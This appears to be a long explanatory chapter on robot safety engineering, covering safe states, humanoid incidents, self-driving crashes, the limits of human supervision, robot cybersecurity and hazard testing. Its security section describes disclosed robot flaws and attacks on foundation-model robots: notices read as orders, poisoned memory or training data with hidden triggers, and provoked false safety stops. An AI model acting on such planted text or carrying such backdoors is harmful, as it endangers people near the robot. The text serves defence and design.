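A designer can start choosing a safe state by asking what each part of the robot does without power. A gripper that opens will drop a coffee pot, while one held shut by a spring will keep hold of the pot but can also keep a finger trapped. Locked brakes stop an arm from falling on a diner, but they also hold it in place if it has already pinned someone's hand to the table. Staff therefore need a way to release the brakes by hand, and enough training to use it while the person is in pain.

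The safe state also depends on where the robot is. Suppose a camera fails while a canteen robot is carrying soup through a doorway. Stopping there would block wheelchairs and possibly a fire exit. If the laser scanner still works, the robot can slow to 0.25 m/s, leave the doorway, park beside a wall, lower the tray and switch off its motors. If the scanner has also failed, the robot should stop where it is and sound an alarm, because driving blind with hot soup is worse than blocking a door for a few minutes.

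The designer needs such an answer for every plausible combination of fault and place. Each fallback can also fail, and because the robot seldom uses it in ordinary work, its faults can stay hidden for months.

### Robots that fall without power

A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright when its power goes off, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stand, so it has no safe unpowered state while standing. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report that the average current humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. They warn that after a catastrophic failure such a machine is likely to fall or slump, and could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

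A stiff, uniform pole gives a rough estimate of how fast a robot falls. If the pole is 1.63 m long and starts 3° off vertical, it hits the floor after about 1.4 s. Its top is moving at 4.3 m/s when it is 1 m above the floor, roughly the height of a four-year-old's head. A real robot's knees may fold and slow the fall, but that speed is about nine times the 0.48 m/s limit from the contact model for a 20 kg arm against an adult's chest.

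The designer can make the robot sit or kneel before it loses power, which is a category 1 stop. This takes time and needs working joints, sensors and balance software. A category 2 stop leaves the robot balancing in place with its motors powered. If the balance software has failed, neither stop is available. The remaining protections are a lighter body, an overhead tether, or a clear area wider than the robot can reach when it falls.

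Existing standards largely omit this problem. The British standards body BSI says that ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and that ISO 13482, on service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes its scope as industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else.

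The draft excludes robots that people ride or wear, robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, and any robot outside an industrial environment. Like ISO 10218, it wouldn't apply in a hospital canteen. It also doesn't cover the hazards of loads such as molten metal or acid. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into a particular application.

In June 2026, ISO listed the document at stage 30.20, meaning committee members were being consulted on a first full draft. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began on 9 January 2026. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3, told a conference on humanoids that the project's target publication date is around May 2028. Meanwhile, manufacturers are selling humanoids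 that perform in front of crowds.

### Humanoid incidents in 2026

Several videos of humanoids hitting people spread widely in 2026. The reports establish a few basic facts about each case, but none cites a published technical investigation.

In the clearest case, a dancing humanoid robot struck a boy in the face in China's Shaanxi province on 21 March, as NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) reports. The robot was performing inside a cordoned-off area, but its outstretched arm could still reach the boy. Handlers pulled it away, but it continued its programmed routine. Zakon.kz's *Ребенку досталась пощечина от робота на шоу в Китае* (2026) adds that the cause was unknown and that nobody had reported how badly the boy was hurt.

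A second child was kicked in the stomach by a robot at a show in Xinjiang. According to Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026), local press reported no serious injury. According to the subtitle of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended", but the article names no engineer and gives no source for this.

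Infobae blames technical faults or programming errors for incidents of this kind, also without evidence. The two show robots may have had no fault. A routine that spins an arm or a leg will hit anyone standing within reach unless the robot detects them and stops. A cordon set farther back would have protected both children whatever the cause.

In Shaoxing on 7 September, an engineer started a humanoid's program, and a few seconds later it moved towards him and kicked the remote control out of his hand. He was unhurt. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) points out that the footage doesn't show any intention to attack. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) claims that the developers blamed faulty control feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor, but doesn't say where they did so. Khaama Press reports that neither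 the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. The outlets also disagree on whether the first or the second kick hit the remote.

The position of the remote matters more for design than the motive of the kick. If the remote was the only way to stop the robot, one kick left nobody able to stop it. It would have been better to have a second person standing well out of reach with a separate stop button.

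The Saratov video is much weaker evidence. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* reports that Volga Store, a Russian electronics shop, posted it on 31 August. In it, a customer pushes a humanoid robot, which then advances on him, kicking and swinging its arms, until a worker grabs it from behind. Nobody reported an injury. But Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* notes that the shop often makes comedy videos with the robot and that this clip may have been staged.

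ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* finds no public technical explanation for the robot's behaviour and no confirmation of its model. It leaves open a fault, a programmed routine, a remote operator, or an attempt to regain balance after the push. Balance recovery could explain a step or two towards the customer, but it doesn't explain the swinging fists well. Charter97's *В России робот вступил в драку с покупателем магазина* (2026) says the robot stopped only when an employee pressed the power button on its back. If so, the employee had to come within range of its arms and legs to stop it.

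### A safety driver as the last barrier

Self-driving cars provide better evidence because investigators had the recorded data. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

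The car detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It predicted an imminent collision only 1.2 s before impact. To avoid needless emergency stops, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in such cases instead of braking hard, and relied on the driver to act. In that second, the car covered about 19 m. The driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

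The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did, and several months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

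The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo made the car, so its results deserve some caution, but they suggest that an independent automatic brake would have been far more useful than a person with nothing to do for most of the journey. They do not settle how much blame such a person should bear.

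### A fallback that made things worse

The Cruise crash in San Francisco shows the opposite failure, in which the car carried out its fallback itself. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

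The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published a report in January 2024 with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of the road. The woman's legs were visible in one camera's view, but the software didn't keep track of them. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

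California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision.

A car with a flat tyre should pull over, since stopping in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but a car with somebody underneath should stay where it is. After an unexpected contact, a canteen robot should also hold its wheels still until a sensor or a person confirms that no sleeve, drip line or foot is caught. Its arm may need a different rule, since holding it still would keep pressing on a trapped hand. The designer could let the arm go slack while the base stays in place.

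### Supervised autonomy and remote assistance

In supervised autonomy, a robot carries out a task itself while a person oversees it. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, places this between teleoperation, where a person controls every movement, and full autonomy, where nobody needs to intervene. Li distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, a person sets a goal and the robot only adjusts its own state. The robot performs simple tasks at the second level and specialist tasks at the third, but a person must watch continuously at both. At the highest, the robot works like a human expert and consults a person when it judges this necessary.

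When a robot consults a person instead of being continuously supervised, safety depends on the robot detecting its own uncertainty rather than on the person noticing its mistakes. A robot that confidently mistakes a cup of tablets for rubbish won't ask for help. Robots that ask too often use up human attention that other robots need.

Remote assistance applies the same idea at a distance. A person at a screen answers a question or suggests a route, while the robot's own software still handles moving safely. This works better than remote driving over a slow connection. If the network drops, a remotely driven robot loses its driver, but a robot waiting for advice can stay still.

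One person's attention runs out quickly. Suppose each canteen robot asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes two minutes:

20 robots × 2 requests × 2 minutes = 80 minutes of attention an hour

10 robots × 2 requests × 2 minutes = 40 minutes of attention an hour

A single supervisor can't help 20 robots at that rate, and the queue would grow throughout lunch. Ten robots would leave the supervisor 20 spare minutes in the hour, but some would still have to wait. If requests arrive at random, two out of three come while the supervisor is busy, and the average wait before help begins is two minutes. If a network fault stops all ten robots at once, the last one waits 18 minutes. The safe state therefore has to stay safe for at least that long, which rules out stopping with a tray of soup over a diner's lap.

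### What happens to people who watch reliable machines

People are poor at watching for rare events, even when they try hard. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

Reliable automation makes the problem worse when the person has other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers performed two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The effect disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task, but few employers would pay someone only to watch robots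 that seldom fail.

If a hospital's supervisors performed like the second group, they would reduce the harm from such failures by a third. A failure that would otherwise injure someone once a year would still injure someone about once every 18 months. Laboratory flight tasks are very different from conditions in a canteen, so the one-third figure is only a guide, but it gives a designer little reason to assume that a supervisor will catch nearly every failure.

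After noticing a problem, a human supervisor still has to take control. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control of an automated car. The average take-over time was about 2.7 s, with study averages ranging from 0.7 s to almost 20 s. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device.

US road engineers commonly allow 2.5 s for a driver to react. If a supervisor takes as long to react, a canteen robot moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 m in that time and needs another 0.15 m to brake. If a diner is also walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 6.5 m before the supervisor reacts. The automatic system in the earlier separation example reacted in 0.1 s.

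Making people watch a machine doesn't ensure that they will intervene when it fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. When the car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, 21 of them crashed, although they were looking at the object. Many had seen the danger and expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks whether the supervisor's eyes are open wouldn't have detected that expectation.

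### When supervision is a real protection

Supervision works best when the robot stops first and then asks. If a canteen robot can't tell whether a cup holds tablets, it can leave the cup alone while a nurse looks at a picture of it. A slow answer then delays the kitchen by a few minutes. If the robot instead carries on unless somebody objects, a person is still supervising it, but the patient loses the tablets if that person answers too slowly.

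The supervisor also needs to see what matters and have a control that works. Someone watching 20 small video images can't see whether a coffee is hot. A stop command that travels through the same software that controls the robot's movements may fail when that software does. The person in danger often can't reach the stop button. Infobae describes an accident at Tesla's Texas factory in which a robot pinned an engineer and another worker had to press the emergency stop.

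When robots ask for approval, a supervisor who rarely sees a dangerous request may well get into the habit of pressing "yes". The ten robots in the example send 20 requests an hour, so if one request in 200 is dangerous, the supervisor sees one about every ten hours. Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screening, so they insert images of fictitious weapons to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A hospital could plant one fake dangerous request an hour, which would make requests that should be refused about ten times as common.

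The hospital could use these tests to estimate roughly how much protection its supervisors provide. A supervisor who caught 40 planted requests in a row could still be missing 7% of such requests. The tests would also have to cover the end of a long shift and times when several robots call at once. The hospital shouldn't rely on supervisors to prevent collisions, because even with practice people can't react within a tenth of a second.

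## Protecting the robot against tampering

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that "robots are only safe if secure". Safety measures depend on nobody having tampered with the robot's software, settings or sensor readings. Someone who can tamper with them can cause the same injuries as a fault, and can choose when and where they happen.

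### Why an attack differs from a fault

The reliability ratings of safety functions account for random failures, not deliberate attacks. Two independent functions rated at level d would almost never fail by chance in the same minute. But if the same software controls both, an intruder who takes it over can switch off both functions on all 20 robots at noon, when the canteen is full.

Engineers plan for this with a threat model, which describes who might interfere with a machine, what they can reach and what they could make it do. In the canteen, these people might include a visitor with a phone, a former employee whose account still works, and a criminal abroad who has broken into the manufacturer's servers. A firewall that keeps the criminal out does not stop the visitor from tampering with the robot while standing beside it.

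As robots become more autonomous, more of their inputs need protection. A welding arm follows its program regardless of any text around it, but a canteen robot with a foundation model reads menus, labels and notices, listens to diners, and may act on all of these without anyone checking. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that changing something the model trusts can then be enough for an attack, even without access to the motors.

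Some researchers classify attacks by where the attacker first gets in, not by the damage that results. If a robot takes soup to the wrong table, it could be because a prankster swapped the table numbers, someone altered the camera image, or an intruder sent false commands to the wheels. The result is the same in each case, but authenticating the wheel commands would prevent only the last attack.

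### Entry points and defences

| Entry point | What an attacker could cause in the canteen | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Robots obey false commands | Authenticated commands and a separate network for the robots |
| Remote access | A stranger drives a robot or watches through its cameras | Least privilege, and a connection the hospital can see and switch off |
| Updates | Altered software runs on the whole fleet | Signed updates |
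| Sensors | The robot overlooks a person, or stops for one who isn't there | Checks across different kinds of sensor |
| Text and images the model reads | The robot treats a notice as an order | Provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from |
| Training data and memory | The fleet learns a harmful habit | Provenance, and quarantine for new data |

An authenticated command carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The robot checks the code and a timestamp, and ignores any command that is unsigned, altered or out of date. Each robot needs its own key, so that a thief who extracts one can't command the other robots. Authentication establishes only who sent a command, so the robot or its server must also check whether that person is allowed to give this command to this robot.

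Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions they need. The canteen's scheduling program can send a robot to a table but can't raise its speed limit, and the manufacturer's technician can read fault codes but can't look through the cameras. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that each Shark robot vacuum had a digital certificate with permissions so broad that its holder could command other people's vacuums. SharkNinja fixed this on its own servers in July 2026.

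Some remote access is left over from development. In Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, a robotics engineer explains that Unitree's four-legged robots often shipped with remote login and low-level control available, while makers of mature products such as cars usually turn these functions off. The functions are useful in a laboratory, but a hospital should have them disabled before its robots start serving meals.

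To sign an update, the manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a private key. The robot recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key, so changing even one character makes the check fail. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot should also refuse to reinstall it. But this could prevent the hospital from restoring an earlier version after a learning update goes wrong. The manufacturer can avoid this conflict by numbering the learned policy separately from the rest of the software, so that the hospital can restore an earlier policy without bringing back old security flaws.

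Comparing readings from different sensors makes false readings less dangerous. If the camera shows an empty aisle but the laser scanner detects something 0.8 m away, the robot should slow down. Two sensors that work on different physical principles are harder for an attacker to fool than two identical cameras. However, an attacker can still delay the robot by disrupting either sensor.

For text and images, Liu and colleagues propose recording the source, authority and time of each piece of information, and which actions it may influence. A "trays here" notice could then help the robot find the hatch but couldn't override an order from the kitchen. These limits are hard to enforce inside a foundation model, which processes orders, notices and overheard speech together and may confuse them. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce them more dependably, for example by letting hot drinks leave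 the hatch only on a signed kitchen order.

Tampered training data can do lasting damage. Liu and colleagues warn that malicious content in a robot's memory may affect many later tasks. Tampered data can also train a model to misbehave only when a particular object or phrase appears, so ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. If the canteen fleet pools its experience, one compromised robot supplies about 5% of the data. Engineers can remove that share only if they have recorded which robot each example came from. Quarantining new data until the Sunday update gives them time to inspect it.

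The last defence is a safety controller, a small separate computer that enforces the limits on speed and force and that the main computer cannot rewrite. The main computer can lower the speed limit but cannot raise it. Only a person standing at the robot with a key can raise the maximum. An intruder with full control of the main computer therefore couldn't drive a canteen robot faster than 1 m/s. They could still film patients, so the other defences are also necessary.

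### Flaws in robots on the market

The closest real case to the canteen involves Pudu Robotics, whose service robots work in restaurants, hotels and hospitals. *From Perception to Action*, a blog post by the security company VicOne, describes a flaw that a researcher disclosed in August 2025. Pudu's management platform required users to log in but reportedly didn't check whether they had permission to control a particular robot. Checking permissions is a very basic control. China's security standard for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025, has five levels of protection, from basic controls to system-wide defences.

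In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, the researcher bobdahacker says that Pudu ignored emails for weeks and acted only after its customers had heard about the flaw. Pudu then fixed everything within two days of replying. This is only the researcher's account, but if it is right, the delay had little to do with how hard the repair was.

Researchers have disclosed several security problems in the humanoids and four-legged robots of the Chinese company Unitree. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that two researchers found an apparent backdoor in its Go1 robot dogs that allowed anyone to spy on customers. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a separate flaw in four newer models, including two humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum, the flaw gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete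 control, and one compromised robot could infect others nearby. Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes.

Unitree responded much better the following year. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme found two flaws in the company's G1 humanoid, one of which let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of it. An attacker could have watched and listened through the robot, which weighs about 40 kg, and disabled its collision detection. Unitree added a missing ownership check to its cloud service and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he praised its cooperation.

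The robots themselves took longer to fix. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), nobody had verified which firmware versions were safe when the flaws became public in August 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, but that Laflamme hasn't checked it. He tested robot-to-robot spread on only two machines in one room, so nobody knows how far an infection would travel through a fleet.

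The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, analysed 255 records of weaknesses in robots from a public database. An attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network without logging in or any action by a user. The group found confirmed fixes for only 127, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 could have serious physical effects. The records cover only reported flaws, so these figures don't show what share of robots in use are vulnerable. Researchers also look hardest at robots they can afford, which Mayoral-Vilches gives as the main reason Unitree gets so much attention.

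Finding such flaws used to take specialist knowledge. IOActive (2026), a security company, describes research with Alias Robotics in which an AI agent assessed consumer robots given only the product name and access to the machine. IOActive concludes that the barrier of expertise "no longer exists". Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a hospital still shouldn't count on its robots being too obscure to attack.

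### Defences in simulation and on real robots

Research has focused on some entry points and neglected others. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attack research and 61 of defence research up to August 2026, each of which can cover several parts of the robot.

| Part of the robot | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Commands, code and tools that turn plans into actions | 29 | 46 |
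| Movement control and shutdown | 5 | 18 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Networks, middleware and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Stored context and memory | 2 | 2 |

Three-quarters of the defence records cover the step where a plan becomes an action. A check at this point can stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it, but it can't detect that the robot's memory or its map of the room is false. For example, if a tampered map shows an occupied chair as empty, the check would classify moving the chair as harmless.

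Networks and cloud services have the fewest defence records per attack record, although Pudu's flaw and part of Unitree's were in these areas. Liu and colleagues caution that their counts measure academic attention, not danger, but the mismatch with the disclosed flaws suggests that researchers have spent more effort on deceiving models than on the ordinary access checks that keep strangers out. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) found a similar gap in 121 studies of humanoids. Most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity.

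The evidence from real robots is also limited. Liu and colleagues report that researchers still run a large fraction of evaluations mainly in simulation, although a growing number use physical arms, mobile robots and four-legged machines. Simulators often idealise camera images, communication delays and the behaviour of safety stops, all of which affect whether a defence works in time. Liu and colleagues recommend testing first in simulation, then with real sensors, and finally on a complete robot at low speed, with soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

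They also want researchers to report separately how often an attack changes the robot's plan and how often it changes what the robot physically does. Suppose 40 out of 100 attacks change the canteen robot's plan, but its other protections stop 30 of those, so the physical success rate is 10%. A hospital needs both figures, because the 40% shows how much it is relying on the remaining protections. The hospital also needs to know how often the defence stops the robot when nobody is attacking it.

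### Who may stop the robot

Most commands should require authentication, but an emergency stop has to work for anyone, because a diner whose sleeve is caught can't log in first. But if a remote stop command needs no login, a stranger can use it to stop the whole fleet. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports such a weakness in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could send it commands without a login, including the emergency stop. Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE listed no fix for it.

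Designers can set different rules for stopping a robot in person and stopping robots remotely. In a canteen with 20 robots, for example, anyone can stop a single robot by pressing its red button, but stopping all 20 from a screen requires a login. Without the login, a prankster would have to walk from robot to robot in full view of the kitchen staff.

Restarting needs much stricter control. Makris, who worked on the 2025 Unitree disclosure, also found flaws in Yarbo's robot lawnmowers. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) records that he controlled mowers from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of *The Verge* in the United States during a demonstration. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* adds that an attacker could re-arm a mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop. In Fox News' *robot mower flaw could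 open home network*, Yarbo co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepts that the "core technical findings are accurate" and that the company's first response didn't reflect how serious they were. On a canteen robot, the emergency stop button should latch mechanically, so that only a person at the robot can release it.

Attackers can also abuse stops that depend on a model's judgement. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that use apparent safety concerns to make a robot refuse or stop repeatedly. The canteen robot should still stop when a child shouts, because one false alarm does very little harm. If it stops ten times in five minutes, it should park out of the way and call the staff.

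### Urgent patches and tested software

A security patch can fix a dangerous flaw, but it also changes software that engineers have already tested for safety. In May 2026, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) announced a flaw in the software of its industrial arms, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty had found that someone who could reach one of the robot's network services could run commands on its controller without logging in. The company released a corrected version and urged all customers to install it as soon as possible. Nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

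A hospital with a similar flaw has reason to hesitate before installing the patch, because it could make the robot less safe around people. Suppose the patch adds a check that delays the canteen robot's reaction to people by 0.1 s. In the earlier separation example, the required distance would rise from 1.09 m to 1.35 m. If the robot kept to the old distance, it would be more secure against intruders but more likely to hit a diner. However, the robot stays vulnerable while the hospital looks for such effects, and attackers can learn of the flaw from a public announcement.

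Universal Robots suggests that customers who can't update at once put the robot behind a firewall, switch off the affected service if they don't use it, or restrict it to trusted computers. Because these measures leave the robot's motion software unchanged, the hospital could apply them on the first day, then retest the patched version on one robot before installing it on the other 19. If the flaw lets strangers move the arms and none of these measures closes it, the robots should stay switched off, and staff can carry the trays until the patch is ready.

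Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping the software that communicates with the outside world separate from the safety controller. An engineer can then patch the communication software without altering the safety controller, and mainly needs to check the connection between them. Manufacturers can fix some flaws on their own servers, as SharkNinja did, without changing the robot's software. This is quick and convenient, but it also lets a manufacturer change who controls a hospital's robots without anyone at the hospital noticing, so the hospital should ask for notice of these changes too.

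## Testing and the decision to release

Before 20 robots start work among patients, somebody has to decide that they are safe enough. Designers check their plans for hazards, then test what they have built. The most serious harms are so rare that a robot can pass every test and still cause one of them later.

### Looking for hazards before building

The older way to look for hazards starts from faults. An engineer lists the robot's parts, works out how each could fail and traces the consequences. For example, if a brake wears out, the robot rolls into a chair. The engineer then estimates how often each part fails and combines the figures into a failure rate for the whole robot.

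The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that this method assumes parts that work independently, behave the same alone as together, and fail at random. Software and people don't fail at random, and accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to switch off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software switched off the engines 40 m above the ground.

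System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts from commands instead of faults. The engineer lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the robot and what information comes back. For each command, the engineer looks for circumstances in which it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to let it run for the wrong length of time. One row for the canteen robot might look like this:

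| Command | Dangerous if not given | Dangerous if given | Dangerous if too early, too late or out of order | Dangerous if stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive forward | The robot is blocking a fire exit during an alarm | A patient is holding on to the robot to stand up | A diner hasn't let go of the tray yet | A bowl has begun to slide and the robot keeps driving |

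The engineer writes each entry in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The second entry becomes "the planner gives the drive command while a patient is holding on to the robot, and the patient may fall". Reversing this gives the requirement that the planner must not give the drive command while anybody is holding on to the robot.

The engineer then looks for ways the planner could violate this requirement. A sensor in the arm might register the patient's grip, and the planner might classify it as the weight of a tray. Or the patient might hold the base, which has no such sensor. No part has failed in either case, so an engineer who listed only faults would probably miss the problem. The designer could add a touch-sensitive rim, or shape the robot so there is nothing to hold.

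Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so this claim deserves some caution, but the Mars lander does show that a list of faults can miss the cause of an accident.

### A worked example in a hospital

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to MammoBot in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. MammoBot is a research prototype with two arms that hold and support patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff can't do this themselves because of the radiation.

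Radiographers, roboticists and people with experience of impaired mobility first helped map the eight stages of the procedure, from starting the robot to releasing the patient. The team then examined each step with a method called SHARD, which has five prompts: the step doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, happens early, happens late, or produces a wrong value. They used STPA to analyse the radiographer's and the patient's mistakes separately. For example, a radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, and a patient might move before the robot's arms have returned to their resting position, or not mention that something hurts.

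Many of the hazards came from bad timing and from people misreading what the robot was doing, rather than from broken components. The team therefore changed the robot's requirements instead of relying on training. Training would do little for patients who meet the robot once every three years, and even less for visitors who eat in a hospital canteen once. Under the new requirements, for example, the robot must wait for a stable period after a change of posture before it continues, and must check the patient's position again after an interruption.

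The study is good evidence that the method finds hazards early enough to change a design. It can't show how many hazards the team missed, because MammoBot isn't yet in clinical use. The study also started from a fixed procedure, whereas a canteen robot that learns new skills has no complete list of steps for engineers to examine.

Similarly, *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that the steps of STPA fit parts that engineers designed, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Such a network may output only joint speeds many times a second, with no separate command for "drive forward", so the analyst has to decide which stretches of movement count as one action. Engineers should also repeat the analysis whenever the robot gains a skill, adding a row for "push", for example, if it learns to push chairs aside.

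### How many safe hours are enough

After the analysis, a hospital would like to know how often the robots will hurt someone. Suppose injuries occur at a constant average rate r per hour. The chance of getting through n hours without one is:

P(no injury) = e^(−r × n)

If an injury rate r would give less than a 5% chance of n hours without an injury, and the robot completes n hours without one, the hospital can rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Setting the chance to 5% gives r × n = 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n injuries per hour.

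To show that the robots injure fewer than one person per 100,000 hours, the hospital needs 300,000 hours without an injury. If 20 robots each work ten hours a day, they accumulate 200 hours a day, so the test takes 1,500 days, or just over four years. If one injury occurs during the test, the hospital needs about 474,000 hours in total, or six and a half years.

Even robots ten times safer than required could fail such a test. At a true rate of one injury per million hours, the fleet has a 26% chance of injuring someone within 300,000 hours. If the robots only just miss the standard, at one injury per 100,000 hours, the hospital should expect three people to be hurt during the test.

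The formula also applies only if conditions during testing resemble those in later use. If a fleet has worked only among adults, the hospital has learned very little about how the robots will behave around children.

The hospital could learn faster by counting milder events, such as light bumps. If it records 30 in a month, it has a reasonable estimate of how often they happen. But it can't assume that injuries will fall at the same rate as bumps, because a robot that learns to steer around chair legs may spill as much coffee as before.

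Engineers sometimes calculate a failure rate from what they know about the parts instead of waiting years to observe it, but the result can be wrong if they leave out a cause of failure. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

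### What an update does to the evidence

The 300,000 hours are evidence about the robots as they were during those hours. An update to the software or the learned policy changes how they behave. It might change only how they grip a greasy plate, or it might also change how close they swing to a diner. Engineers usually can't tell which from the changed numbers in a neural network.

If the canteen robots receive a new policy every Sunday, each version works for 1,400 hours before the next one replaces it. A week without injuries gives an upper bound on the injury rate of 3/1,400 per hour, or one injury per 467 hours. The hospital couldn't rule out an injury every two or three days on that week's evidence alone.

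The earlier hours still have some value after an update. If the update leaves the brakes and the separate safety controller unchanged, the evidence about how well the robot stops still applies, provided that the new policy doesn't make it carry heavier loads or drive on wetter floors. The evidence about what the robot chooses to pick up is much weaker. Engineers have to judge how much of the old record to count, and there is no formula for this. The hospital can make the judgement easier by updating less often and changing one thing at a time.

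### Simulation, proof and physical tests

Since nobody can wait four years for each version, engineers combine several kinds of evidence. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous workplaces, describes how three methods support each other. Physical tests are realistic but can cover only a few situations. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can cover every situation but often needs a simplified model of the robot. Simulation falls between the two. If the methods' results conflict, for example because a real robot takes longer to stop than the simulated one, engineers correct the simulation and run it again.

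Formal verification works best on small components. Suppose the canteen robot's stopping logic has ten yes-or-no inputs, such as "button pressed" and "scanner working", and four modes. That makes 2¹⁰ × 4 = 4,096 combinations, and a computer can check in moments that none of them leaves the motors running after someone presses the button. A neural network that reads camera images is far harder to verify, because even a picture made of 100 by 100 black or white dots has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions.

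The white paper therefore recommends using the strongest methods on the most critical components. Where a learned component is too complicated to verify, its output should pass through a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse, like the filters and guards described earlier. The paper also recommends monitoring the robot while it works, because the designers' assumptions about its environment may be wrong.

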